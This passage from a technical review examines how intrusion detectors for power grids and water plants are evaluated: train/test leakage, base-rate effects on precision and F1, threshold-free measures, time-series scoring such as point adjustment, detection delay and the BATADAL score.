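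The simulator produces the training and test days from the same formulas, so holding out a day removes very little that the model could have learned. A small drop therefore does not make simulated data a better guide to a real grid. The gas result is also less certain than it looks, because the drop was only 0.001 above the 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance as a meaningful effect, and it varied by 0.013 between the five blocks of time.

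### A ladder of stricter tests

Hoque and colleagues tried to separate leakage from drift by testing a random forest in four ways. Their data consist of 1,529 half-second windows that combine network traffic with physical measurements, each classed as normal operation or one of five kinds of attack.

| Test | How it divides the data | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | five random parts, each tested once | 0.96 ± 0.01 |
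| Time-blocked | five unbroken stretches of time, each tested once | 0.93 ± 0.06 |
| Rolling-origin | training up to a cut-off, testing on the next 15%, with eight cut-offs | 0.88 ± 0.06 |
| Final hold-out | training on the first 75% of each class, testing on the last 25% | 0.80 |

The time-blocked test removes most of the leakage, because a window's neighbours are nearly always in the same block. But when the test block comes from the middle of a recording, the training set still includes data from after it, and so reflects some later conditions. In the rolling-origin test, the model trains only on earlier data. Hoque and colleagues therefore attribute the first drop, of 0.03, to leakage and most of the rest to drift.

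The order of the four scores is believable, but the exact split between the two causes is less certain. The drop of 0.03 is smaller than the spread between time blocks, and the early rolling-origin tests train on only half the data, which could lower the score without any drift. The eight rolling-origin scores range from 0.77 to 0.97, so a single unlucky cut-off could explain the final hold-out's 0.80. Hoque and colleagues sensibly use 0.88 as their main result and 0.80 as a pessimistic one. The windows also add up to less than 13 minutes, so any drift happened within brief laboratory sessions and is weak evidence of what a change of season or a new substation would do.

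Their comparison of five types of model is firmer evidence against shuffling. Every model scored between 0.05 and 0.12 lower on the rolling-origin test than on the shuffled one. The largest drop was for a neural network that takes five consecutive windows as input, which fell from 0.99, the best shuffled score, to 0.87. With shuffled data, a model that covers a longer stretch of time has more chances to match a test window to an adjacent one in the training data. The four nonlinear models all scored between 0.86 and 0.89 on the rolling-origin test, so the choice of test affected the score more than the choice among those models.

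### When each attack has its own recording

These data have another problem that none of the four tests removes: the laboratory recorded each class in a separate session. If the network happened to be busier throughout the ransomware session, a model could learn that heavy traffic means ransomware. It would pass a chronological test too, because the last quarter of that session would be as busy as the first three.

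The two features that most influenced Hoque and colleagues' model were the number of packets in a window and their total size, either of which could reflect the recording session as easily as the attack. They describe their scores on this dataset as an upper bound on how well a detector can separate the attacks, and say that confirming the scores would require recordings in which several classes share a session.

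MSU/ORNL is better in this respect. Each file contains one unbroken run of nearly all of the 37 scenarios, so when a researcher holds out a file, the other files still give the model examples of normal operation and of the attacks. A laboratory that cannot record everything again could at least record normal operation in two sessions and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier succeeds, the sessions differ in ways a model can recognise, and some of the detector's score may come from those differences.

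Staged attacks can also be too easy to detect because their values are implausible. In the gas-pipeline data, some injected pressure readings are as high as 3.4 × 10³⁸, about the largest number that a common computer format can hold. At first, the models could not use the pressure feature, because rescaling by the huge standard deviation these readings produced gave every ordinary reading the same value. When Islam and Shihavuddin put the pressure on a logarithmic scale, the scores of most of their small models rose from 0.54–0.59 to 0.73–0.76. They attribute the gain to the injected readings. A simple range check would catch the most extreme of these, so the higher scores are not good evidence that the models would detect a plausible false pressure.

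### How narrow the testing has been

Testing on several datasets gives some protection against the quirks of each, but few researchers have done it. Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 609 papers published up to 2021 that proposed intrusion detectors for industrial systems. Of these, 509 used a single dataset, and the average paper used 1.3. Only a third of the papers used any public dataset, although public data had become more common by the end of the period. Just two datasets, SWaT and the gas pipeline, appeared in a fifth of the papers. Researchers who combined public datasets mostly took them from the same laboratory, and only seven papers used data from two different origins.

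A researcher with one type of detector may find half the public datasets awkward to use. SWaT has seven attack-free days, which suit a detector that learns only what is normal, but its attacks are not repeated. The gas-pipeline data have no separate attack-free part, but they repeat the same attacks many times, which suits a detector that learns from labelled examples.

Still, the split results above show that relying on a single dataset can mislead. A researcher would have concluded that shuffling ruins a test if they had used only MSU/ORNL, but that it hardly matters if they had used only the simulated 14-bus grid. Both 2026 preprints used at least three sources. Even then, Hoque and colleagues had no single source with real network traffic, real measurements and a known grid layout, so they could examine each part of their detector only on the data that supported it.

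Repeated use of the same datasets creates another problem, because a detector may be tested only on kinds of attack it has already seen. Lamberts and colleagues describe a study that shuffled the gas-pipeline data and split them at random, so the model had probably seen examples of every attack before the test. Such a test cannot show whether a detector would notice a new kind of attack. To measure that, an evaluator has to leave whole attack types out of the training data. *AquaSense-ICS* did this, and its models scored below the constant predictor.

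### Live exercises

Another way to get unfamiliar attacks is to invite people to invent them. Adepu and Mathur (2018), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest*, describe two contests on the SWaT treatment plant. The organisers gave teams from companies and universities technical details of the plant a month in advance, along with published descriptions of the detectors. Teams earned more points for evading more detectors. In 2016, six teams each had 12 hours to observe the network and three hours to attack it, and they launched 18 attacks. In 2017, five teams launched 31 attacks.

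Adepu and Mathur entered their own detector, Water Defense, which checks the plant against physical rules. For example, if an inlet valve is open, the flow meter next to it should show a flow. The rules come from the plant's design, not from machine learning, but the same exercise could test a machine-learning model. Water Defense caught 10 of the 18 attacks in 2016. In 2017, a version running inside the plant's controllers caught 21 of 31, and a version that applied the same rules to the plant's data archive caught 24. The three extra attacks had falsified the archive, which the controllers do not read.

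The catch rate depends heavily on which attacks count. Six of the eight missed attacks in 2016 did not disturb the treatment process while the teams were watching. One, for instance, blanked an operator's screen. Water Defense monitors only the process, so leaving these six out raises its catch rate from 56% (10 of 18) to 83% (10 of 12). Adepu and Mathur add, however, that one of the six might have disturbed the process if it had gone on longer. Both figures are defensible, so an evaluator should decide on the scope before the exercise, when nobody knows which choice will favor the detector. The number of attacks is also small. Even if the 18 attacks were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the 56% rate would run from about 34% to 75%, so the results cannot show whether the detector improved between the two years.

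False alarms are harder to count in a live exercise than in a recorded dataset. Attackers try things out between their official attempts, and the effects of an attack can outlast it, as Lamberts and colleagues point out for SWaT. An alarm outside the recorded attacks could therefore be a false alarm, a correct response to something that nobody wrote down, or an after-effect. If evaluators cannot tell which, they cannot calculate precision or the false-positive rate for the exercise. Running the plant for a few days without attackers gives a usable false-positive rate for normal operation, and recording all network traffic during the exercise helps explain some of the doubtful alarms later.

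### Choosing the split

The right way to split data into training and test sets depends on how the data were produced. The evaluator should always use the training set alone to calculate scaling factors, choose fill-in values for missing data and reduce the number of features. Otherwise, information about the test set reaches the model through these steps.

With one long recording, the evaluator should split the data by time, train on the earlier part and leave a gap before the test. The gap must be longer than the distance over which nearby training rows inflate the score. About ten rows would be enough on MSU/ORNL. On other data, the evaluator can plot the score against the distance to the nearest training row and see where it levels off. If each input summarises the last ten minutes, the gap must also be at least ten minutes, or the same readings will appear on both sides. Each attack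 should stay entirely on one side of the split. It is better to repeat the test with several splits than to rely on one. With 100 days of data, the evaluator could train on days 1–50 and test on days 52–60, then train on days 1–60 and test on days 62–70, and continue to day 100. This gives five scores, and the worst is worth reporting along with the average.

The usual objection to rolling-origin scores is that they are noisy. In the tests by Hoque and colleagues, their spread was 0.06, compared with 0.01 for the shuffled test. But the shuffled test measures how well the detector does when it already knows the labels of the neighbouring moments, which no operator needs to know.

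With several recordings, the evaluator should hold out whole recordings and rotate them until each has been in the test data once. The 15 MSU/ORNL files, for example, make five groups of three. The sample size for any claim about new recordings is then 15 files, not 78,368 rows, so small differences between models are weak evidence. When Islam and Shihavuddin compared a classical model with a quantum one on 20 different choices of held-out files, the sign of the difference changed on seven of them. Comparing two models on each group separately shows this instability, which a single average hides. If each class has only one recording, holding it out would remove the class from training. The evaluator then has to split each recording by time into training and test data and present the score as an upper bound.

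Simulated test data made with a new random seed still come from the same formulas as the training data, so the evaluator should hold out whole days and also change something that the simulator normally keeps the same or mixes evenly. For example, Islam and Shihavuddin's simulator creates attacks that shift the grid's angles by three amounts, the smallest between about 0.3 and 1.1 degrees. Training on the two larger shifts and testing on the smallest would show whether the detector's near-perfect score depends on having seen attacks of every size. The grid's layout is also worth changing, because real operators take lines out of service for maintenance, and a detector that has learned only one layout may treat normal readings from another as an attack.

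## Choosing detection measures when attacks are rare

Even without leakage, a test set can give misleading results, because it almost always contains a far higher proportion of attacks than a real grid would see. Attacks make up 71% of the rows in the MSU/ORNL data and about 12% in SWaT. Researchers stage this many because they need more than a handful of examples to estimate recall. But precision, F1 and several other common measures change with the base rate, so their values on such data are a poor guide to a detector's performance in service.

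### The base-rate calculation

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) uses a medical test to explain the problem. The test gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber the sick. Most people guess a much higher figure because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

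The same reasoning applies to a detector. If π is the base rate, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose a grid's state estimator runs every five minutes, or 105,120 times a year, and a detector checks every run. One attack occurs that year and lasts two hours, so it covers 24 runs. The detector has a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 1%:

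- true alarms: 24 × 0.95 ≈ 23
- false alarms: 105,096 × 0.01 ≈ 1,051
- precision: 23 / (23 + 1,051) ≈ 0.02

At the real base rate, where 0.02% of runs are attacked, about 98% of the detector's alarms are false and its F1 is about 0.04. Its accuracy is 99.0%, lower than the 99.98% of a detector that never raises an alarm. On a balanced test set, with as many attacked runs as normal ones, the same detector has a precision of 0.99 and an F1 of 0.97.

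Axelsson's main conclusion is that the false-positive rate limits what a detector can achieve. In the grid example, raising recall from 0.95 to 1 would increase precision only from 2.1% to 2.2%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would increase it to 18%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.02%. The rate a control room needs also depends on how many false alarms it can tolerate. Axelsson's own example was an office network that logged a million records a day, in which two intrusions affected ten records each. Even a detector with perfect recall would need a false-positive rate of 0.001% for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

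The frequency of attacks is the least certain number in the calculation. With ten such attacks a year, the grid detector's precision would be 18%. In a year with none, its precision would be zero, as would that of any other detector that raised an alarm. Since nobody knows how many attacks will happen next year, an evaluator should report precision for several base rates.

*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (Stamp, 2022) covers the detection of intruders who misuse legitimate Windows programs in office computing. Stamp balanced the data with artificial malicious examples, and the models averaged an F1 of 0.994 in testing. On a live stream of commands, they raised far more false alarms than expected, which Stamp attributes to the base rate. The paper doesn't report how many. A higher false-positive rate could also have contributed,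 because the live commands may have differed from the test data.

### The same detector under each measure

The table below shows results for the grid detector at three base rates and for the detector that never raises an alarm. The two areas depend on the assumption that anomaly scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for normal runs and one for attacked runs.

| Measure | 71% attacks (as in MSU/ORNL) | 50% attacks | 0.023% attacks (the grid) | Never alarms, on the grid |
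|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.9998 |
| F1, attack class | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0 (by convention) |
| Area under ROC curve | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.50 |
| Area under precision-recall curve | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.62 | 0.0002 |
| Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

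**Accuracy** is the share of observations labelled correctly. As attacks become rarer, it approaches 1 − F, where F is the false-positive rate, and recall affects it less and less. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, objects that accuracy gives a correctly ignored packet the same weight as a detected attack, although ignoring a harmless packet has no security value. Lamberts and colleagues point out that a detector that never raises an alarm scores 0.88 on the public SWaT dataset, so a published accuracy of 0.85 there would be below that baseline.

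**F1** measures how closely the alarms match the attacks, and it ignores normal observations that raise no alarm. F1 also depends heavily on the base rate. A detector that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.83 on MSU/ORNL and 0.0005 on the grid. Lamberts and colleagues suggest a variant, F0.1, that counts precision ten times as heavily as recall. F0.1 suits operators who care mainly about false alarms, but it almost equals precision. For the grid detector, both are 0.02.

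**Macro-F1** is the unweighted average of a model's F1 scores on each class. With two classes, the normal class makes up half of that average, and when attacks are rare, nearly every detector scores close to 1 on it. The grid detector therefore gets 0.52 and the detector that never raises an alarm gets 0.50, although the first catches 95% of the attacked runs and the second catches none.

Macro-F1 also depends on the number of classes. Its chance floor is 1 divided by that number, so it is 0.50 for two classes and 0.17 for the six in Hoque and colleagues' main dataset. In *Stop Early, Stay Simple*, no model exceeded a macro-F1 of 0.45 on MSU/ORNL with whole files held out, while Islam and Shihavuddin reached 0.594. This does not show that Islam and Shihavuddin built a better detector, because theirs only had to tell attacks from natural events, while the models in *Stop Early, Stay Simple*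 had to tell faults from injected data.

**Balanced accuracy** is the average of recall and the share of normal observations that raise no alarm, (R + 1 − F)/2. It gives the two classes equal weight and does not depend on the base rate. The equal weighting is misleading because one percentage point of recall changes the score as much as one percentage point of false positives, although on the grid the first amounts to about a quarter of one attacked run a year and the second to 1,051 false alarms. A detector with a recall of 0.99 and a false-positive rate of 5% would also score 0.97, but it would raise 5,255 false alarms a year.

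The **Matthews correlation** is the ordinary correlation between alarms and attacks, coded as ones and zeros. It runs from −1 to 1, and random guessing scores 0. For a detector that beats chance, it can be written as

√[(R − F)(P + N − 1)]

where P is precision and N is the share of observations without an alarm that are in fact normal. R − F stays the same at every base rate. P + N − 1 doesn't, and on the grid it pulls the score down to 0.14.

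The Matthews correlation is harder to inflate than accuracy because it uses all four counts, but it still merges different failures into one number. A second detector that catches only 2% of attacked runs and never raises a false alarm would also have a Matthews correlation of 0.14 and an F1 of 0.04. The first detector raises many false alarms and the second misses almost every attack, so anyone choosing between them needs recall and the false-positive rate separately.

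### Measures that do not need a threshold

Except for the areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves, all the measures above describe a detector at one threshold, so a poor score may be due to the choice of threshold. If the grid detector's scores follow the two bell curves, a higher threshold would give it a recall of 0.65 and a false-positive rate of 0.017%. It would then produce about 16 true alarms and 18 false ones a year, and the same model's F1 would rise from 0.04 to 0.54. The two areas avoid this problem by averaging over all thresholds.

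*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that the precision-recall area is not always the better choice when attacks are rare. It found 424 papers that claim it is, 167 of them without a citation. The proof starts from the share of normal observations that have a higher anomaly score than a given attack. The ROC area is 1 minus the average of these shares over all attacks. The precision-recall area uses the same shares but first divides each by the share of all observations that score above that attack. Few observations have very high scores, so the division gives extra weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking. The precision-recall area also includes the base rate as a factor.

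A small example shows the difference. Two detectors each rank 100 normal observations and two attacks:

| Detector | Normal observations above the first attack | Normal observations above the second attack | ROC area | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.13 |

An operator who has time to check only the top few alarms should choose A, which has the larger precision-recall area. An operator who must find both attacks should choose B, which finds them after 10 false alarms instead of 20. Attacks are equally rare in both cases, so their rarity doesn't determine which detector is better. McDermott and colleagues recommend the ROC area when misses are the most harmful mistake or when nobody knows how harmful each mistake is, and the precision-recall area when false alarms do much more harm than misses. This advice is less helpful for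 a control room, where a missed attack can be disastrous and false alarms are numerous enough to make operators ignore the detector.

With few attacks, the precision-recall area is also noisy. If one normal observation moved above A's top-ranked attack, A's precision-recall area would fall from 0.55 to 0.30, while its ROC area would barely change. *Resolving power* (2023) gives the same warning about small samples and strong imbalance. It also notes that the choice between the two areas matters only when the detectors' curves cross, because otherwise both areas rank the detectors in the same order.

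### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

The ROC curve includes the thresholds an operator might use, but they barely affect the area under it. Thresholds with a false-positive rate below 0.1% take up a thousandth of the horizontal axis, so they can add at most 0.001 to the area. Two detectors could both have an area of 0.99 even if one caught most attacks at those thresholds and the other caught none.

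A more direct approach is to choose a low false-positive rate and report the recall at that rate. Operators can then see what share of attacks the detector would catch for a given number of false alarms. Neither recall nor the false-positive rate depends on the base rate of attacks, although both can change if the attacks or normal operation change. Readers can also use them to calculate precision with their own estimate of the base rate.

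For one measure in their benchmark, Islam and Shihavuddin set the detection threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate on validation data, which they keep separate from the training and test data. They then measure recall and the false-positive rate on the test data. The second measurement is necessary because the false-positive rate on test data can differ from the target, and a detector that exceeds the target gains some recall by raising more alarms. On a simulated 118-bus grid, Hoque and colleagues aimed for a 5% false-positive rate with three detectors and got 1.1%, 5.6% and 6.7%.

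The main weakness of this measure is that confirming very low rates takes a lot of attack-free data. If a detector raises no false alarms in n independent observations, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 3/n. To show that the rate is below the 0.02% in the grid example, an evaluator would need about 15,000 attack-free runs, or 52 days of operation. Consecutive runs resemble each other and so are not independent, which means the evaluator would need a longer period.

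A false-positive rate also means little unless readers know how long each observation lasts. Hoque and colleagues' detector for IEC-104 traffic flags 2.4% of normal two-minute windows, or about six in an eight-hour shift. With half-second windows, the same rate would produce nearly 1,400 false alarms per shift. In Erbacher's example, a network receives about 120 million packets an hour, and mistakenly flagging 0.37% of them would cause about 443,000 false alarms in that time. Evaluators should therefore convert the rate into false alarms per shift or per year.

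They should also write out the formula, because Erbacher found that papers use "false alarm rate" for several different quantities. For the grid detector, the rate could be 1% (the share of normal runs flagged), 98% (the share of alarms that are false), 5% (the share of attacked runs missed) or 3% (the average of the 1% and the 5%). Papers also differ on "detection rate", with some using it for recall (95% here) and others for precision (2%).

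### Averages that hide a missed attack

Even recall at a fixed false-positive rate can mislead if it combines several kinds of attack. Hoque and colleagues tested a detector on real IEC-104 traffic, with 637 attacked windows and 6,470 normal ones. At the 2.4% false-positive rate, they found:

| Attack | What it changes | Attacked windows | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report blocking | structure of the traffic | 65 | 0.98 | 0.92–1.00 |
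| Replay | structure of the traffic | 105 | 0.87 | 0.79–0.92 |
| Machine-in-the-middle | reported or commanded values | 207 | 0.35 | 0.29–0.42 |
| Masquerade | reported or commanded values | 148 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Value change | reported or commanded values | 112 | 0.11 | 0.06–0.18 |

Recall over all 637 windows is about 0.45, and the plain average of the five recalls is 0.53. Neither number is close to the recall for any single attack. The overall figure also depends on how many windows of each kind the test includes. With ten times as many report-blocking and replay windows, it would rise to about 0.78, although the detector would be just as bad at detecting manipulated values.

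The detector reads only packet headers, which show which devices communicate, how often and with what type of message. Blocking or replaying messages disturbs that pattern, but a false measurement or command travels in the body of an otherwise normal message, which the detector does not read. Hoque and colleagues also tried features based on the sequence of commands, which did little better. They conclude that a better model would not help without access to the values in the message body. Taken alone, an overall recall of 0.45 might suggest that the model needs more training.

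These recalls may be optimistic because they come from fivefold cross-validation rather than from tests on a later period. The intervals are probably also too narrow because their calculation assumes that windows from the same attack are independent. Still, neither problem is likely to explain a gap as large as 0.35 to 0.87.

For each attack type, the chance floor is the false-positive rate, since a detector that cannot distinguish an attack from normal operation flags both equally often. The recall of 0.11 for value changes is low, but it is more than four times the floor of 0.024. Hoque and colleagues combined network features with the residuals of state estimation on a simulated 14-bus grid. Recall was 1.00 for structural attacks, 1.00 for crude changes to measurements and 0.06 for stealthy false data injection, with a false-positive rate of 0.06. The three recalls average 0.69, even though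 the detector flagged stealthy injections no more often than normal operation.

One long attack can distort recall in the same way. In SWaT, a single attack accounts for 63% of all attacked rows. Lamberts and colleagues tested a detector that missed this attack, so its recall was low even though it caught most of the others. Measures that count each attack as one interval avoid this distortion.

### The case for F1 and AUC

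Researchers who develop a detector usually don't know where it will run, how often attackers will strike or how serious a false alarm will be. McDermott and colleagues argue that there is then no reason to value correcting one ranking error over another, and the ROC area weights all such corrections equally. Researchers who use it also don't have to choose a false-positive rate, which might favour their own model. A more modest argument for F1 is that two detectors compared on the same test set face the same base rate.

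This defence works better for the ROC area than for F1. An F1 score always includes a base rate, namely that of the test set, and changing it can reverse a comparison. Suppose the grid detector competes with a more cautious one:

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | F1, balanced test set | F1, real grid | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 1% | 0.97 | 0.04 | 1,051 |
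| Cautious | 0.80 | 0.05% | 0.89 | 0.40 | 53 |

A researcher with the balanced data would choose the original detector, but an operator would probably choose the cautious one, because it still flags about 19 of the 24 attacked runs and causes one false alarm a week instead of three a day. Reporting recall and the false-positive rate would have shown this trade-off even if the true base rate was unknown. The ROC area doesn't depend on the base rate either, but it cannot show whether a detector works at the low false-positive rates that a control room needs, so it is more useful for discarding weak models early than for choosing the final one.

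### A rule for choosing

The choice of measure should follow from the decision that the result will support.

| Decision | Main measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to use a detector on a real system | recall for each attack type at a fixed, low false-positive rate | false alarms per shift, and precision at several plausible base rates |
| Which of several models to develop further | ROC area, and recall at the same low false-positive rate for every model | F1 or macro-F1, with the chance floor and the share of attacks in the data |
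| How a detector compares with published ones | recall and false-positive rate, on the same data and split | the formulas and the length of an observation |

If several attack types matter, the evaluator should decide beforehand which ones the detector must catch and set a minimum recall for each, so that a high score on other attacks cannot compensate for missing one of these minimums. Hoque and colleagues similarly advise looking at the recall for each attack and the false-alarm rate before macro-F1.

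Papers should always print the confusion matrix, with a separate row for each attack type. Readers can use it to calculate accuracy, F1, balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation, and to recalculate precision for their own base rate. They cannot recover the counts from an F1 score. Only about a tenth of the papers that Lamberts and colleagues surveyed published a confusion matrix.

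## Scoring alarms over time

The measures described so far score each observation separately, but attacks and alarms span many observations. If a detector flags only the first five minutes of a ten-hour attack, its recall is below 1%, even though it has done its main job by getting an operator to investigate. Flagging only the last hour gives a recall of 10%, although the damage has probably happened by then. An evaluator therefore has to decide how much credit to give for flagging part of an attack and for raising an alarm late.

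How much the choice of measure matters depends on the data. Lamberts and colleagues ran five detectors on the gas-pipeline data, where each label belongs to a single network packet, and nearly every measure ranked them in the same order. On SWaT, where an attack can last for hours, the ranking of five other detectors depended heavily on the measure. Yet about 90% of the measures in the 609 papers that Lamberts and colleagues surveyed score observations one by one, and only 48 of those papers reported how long detection took.

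### Point adjustment

The most widely used remedy is point adjustment, which Xu, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018 for monitoring web applications. If a detector flags any reading during an anomaly, the evaluator counts every reading in it as flagged, then calculates precision, recall and F1. The reasoning is that an operator who receives one alert will look at the data and find the rest.

Suppose a water utility takes one reading a minute and has 10,000 readings, 1,000 of them taken during a single attack. A useless detector flags 1% of the readings at random.

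| | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked readings flagged | 10 | 1,000 |
| Attacked readings missed | 990 | 0 |
| Normal readings flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Precision | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| Recall | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

If a detector flags 1% of readings at random, the chance that it flags at least one of the 1,000 readings in an attack is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. The adjusted score then counts all 1,000 readings as detected, while each false alarm counts only once. The operator would see about 100 alerts, 90 of them false, but the adjusted precision is 0.92.

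The score is inflated because the attack is long. If the same 1,000 attacked readings were split into 100 attacks of ten readings each, random flags would hit only about one attack in ten, and the adjusted F1 would be about 0.16. Sørbø and Ruocco (2023) point out in *Navigating the Metric Maze* that the anomalies in Xu and colleagues' own data were much shorter than those in some of the datasets to which other researchers later applied the method.

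Kim, Choi and colleagues exposed the problem in 2022, in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*. According to Sørbø and Ruocco's summary, a detector that outputs random noise can beat the best published methods on most of the common benchmark datasets with point adjustment. A high adjusted F1 in an older paper is therefore very weak evidence that the detector works.

### The replacements

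Adding a second detector to the example makes the replacements easier to compare. This steady detector raises an alarm 200 readings after the attack starts and holds it until 50 readings after the attack ends. Its F1 is 0.86 without point adjustment and 0.98 with it, so after adjustment it looks barely better than random flags.

Kim and colleagues proposed PA%K, a stricter version of point adjustment that applies the adjustment only if the detector has flagged at least K% of the attack. With K at 20, the random detector gets no adjustment because it flags about 1% of the attack, so its F1 stays at 0.02. The weakness of PA%K is its sharp cut-off, because a detector that flags the first 19% of an attack and then stops gets almost no credit, even though the operator received an early warning.

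Event counts don't depend on how long attacks or alarms last. Each attack with at least one flagged reading is a true positive, each attack without one is a false negative, and each unbroken alarm that overlaps no attack is a false positive. The random detector therefore gets one true positive and about 89 false positives. However, Sørbø and Ruocco note that a detector can get a perfect score by raising one alarm that covers the whole recording. They prefer a composite F1, which combines recall over attacks with precision over single readings. By that measure, the permanent alarm would score 0.18 in the example.

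An evaluation can count every attack equally or give longer attacks more weight. *TimeSeriesBench* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for monitoring software systems, weights an anomaly of k readings by ln(k + e), on the assumption that longer anomalies tend to be more serious. An attack of 1,000 readings then counts 2.7 times as much as one of ten readings, whereas weighting in proportion to length would make it count 100 times as much. In a power grid, a short attack can be more dangerous than a long one, so this weighting needs a reason specific to the plant.

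Range-based precision and recall give partial credit. The recall for one attack is

αE + (1 − α)γC

where E is 1 if the detector flagged any of the attack and 0 otherwise, C is the share of the attack it flagged, and α sets the balance between the two. The factor γ can reduce the score when the alarm comes in several pieces, and C can give extra weight to early readings. Overall recall is the average over attacks, and precision is the average share of each alarm that lies inside an attack. With α = 0.2 and no penalty for pieces, the steady detector's recall is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84. This flexibility makes results hard to compare, because two papers can both report "range-based F1" with different settings.

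Under the enhanced time-series aware measures (eTaPR), an attack counts as detected only if the detector flags at least a set share of it, and an alarm counts as correct only if at least a set share of it lies inside an attack. Attacks and alarms that meet these minimums earn credit for the detection and for the amount of overlap. If the minimum is 10% of the attack, the random detector fails and the steady one passes. Precision weights each alarm by the square root of its length, so 100 false alarms of one minute weigh ten times as much as one of 100 minutes. This suits a control room, where every new alarm interrupts someone. In the comparison by Lamberts and colleagues, one detector led on many measures despite a stream of short false alarms, and it scored poorly only on eTaPR. A simple plot of alarms against time also revealed the problem.

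Affiliation measures score alarms by their distance in time from attacks instead of by overlap. The evaluator divides the recording into zones with one attack each. For every flagged reading, they calculate the probability that a randomly chosen reading in the zone would be further from the attack than the flagged one. Precision is the average of these probabilities. Recall is calculated in the same way, using the distance from each attacked reading to the nearest flag. An alarm that narrowly misses an attack therefore keeps most of its credit, which is useful if the labels are imprecise.

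Random flags score too high under this method. In the example, their precision is about 0.5, because a random flag is closer to the attack than another random reading about half the time. Their recall is about 0.99, because 100 flags are scattered over the recording and the nearest flag to an attacked reading is on average about 50 readings away. Their F1 is therefore 0.67.

Volume under the surface (VUS) needs no detection threshold. The evaluator adds a buffer of length l around each attack, in which the label falls gradually from 1 to 0, and calculates the area under the ROC or precision-recall curve with these softened labels. Recall also depends on the share of attacks that the detector has touched at all. If A(l) is the area for buffer l, the final score averages it over all buffers up to a maximum L:

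VUS = (1/L) ∫₀ᴸ A(l) dl

The averaging avoids a choice of one buffer, but the evaluator still has to choose L.

The table gives the F1 scores of the two detectors. VUS is missing because it needs the underlying anomaly scores.

| Measure | Random flags | Steady detector |
|---|---|---|
| Single readings | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| Point adjustment | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| PA%K, K = 20 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Event counts | 0.02 | 1.00 |
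| Composite | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| Range-based, α = 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.89 |
| Affiliation | 0.67 | 0.99 |

### Detection delay

None of these scores says directly how long the operator had to wait. Detection delay does:

delay = time of the first alarm during the attack − time the attack started

The start of an attack is not always obvious. Lamberts and colleagues report that attacks on SWaT can take some time to have a visible effect because the treatment process is slow. A detector that monitors water levels cannot raise an alarm before a level changes, while one that monitors network traffic may detect the attacker's first command. It is best to record the times of both the first command and the first visible effect, and to say which one the delay is measured from.

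An average delay leaves out the attacks the detector missed, so a detector that catches only obvious attacks can look fast. A better summary is the share of all attacks flagged within k readings, with k chosen from the time available to respond. Si and colleagues offer a similar rule that counts an anomaly as detected only if the first flag comes within k readings. They treat its results as supplementary because some datasets don't reliably mark when an anomaly starts.

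Delay also means nothing without the false-positive rate. In the example, the random detector's first flag comes after about 100 readings on average, twice as fast as the steady detector's. If flags are independent and the false-positive rate is F, the chance floor for detection within k readings is

1 − (1 − F)ᵏ

At a false-positive rate of 1%, random flags catch about 10% of attacks within ten readings and 95% within 300, so meeting a longer deadline is weaker evidence that a detector works.

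### The BATADAL score

BATADAL, the water-network contest whose data many researchers still use, put delay directly into its ranking. Taormina, Galelli and colleagues describe the scoring in *Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms* (2018). It has two parts with equal weight:

S = 0.5 × T + 0.5 × B

T is 1 minus the average ratio of detection delay to attack duration. A missed attack's delay counts as its full duration. B is the balanced accuracy over individual readings.

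| Detector | T | B | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Permanent alarm | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Random flags, 1% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| No alarms | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The BATADAL score handles missed attacks sensibly and ranks the steady detector first. But a permanent alarm scores 0.75, so a result of 0.80 is much less impressive than it sounds. Anyone quoting a BATADAL score should include these baselines.

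Dividing the delay by the attack's duration is also questionable, because the operator cares about the time left to prevent damage, however long the attack lasts. A three-hour delay lowers T by 0.30 for a ten-hour attack and by 0.03 for a 100-hour attack. If the tank overflows after two hours, both alarms come too late.

### How easily random detectors fool the replacements

Most of the evidence for the newer measures comes from the researchers who proposed them. Lyu (2026) tested the measures independently in a preprint, *Did We Actually Fix It?*. Lyu ran detectors with no skill, such as random noise, random walks and regularly spaced spikes, on 250 series from a public anomaly archive, each with one anomaly, and compared their scores with the best score that any of six real detectors reached on the same series. A measure failed on a series if a no-skill detector reached 90% of that best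 score, and Lyu called a measure gameable if it failed on at least a quarter of the series.

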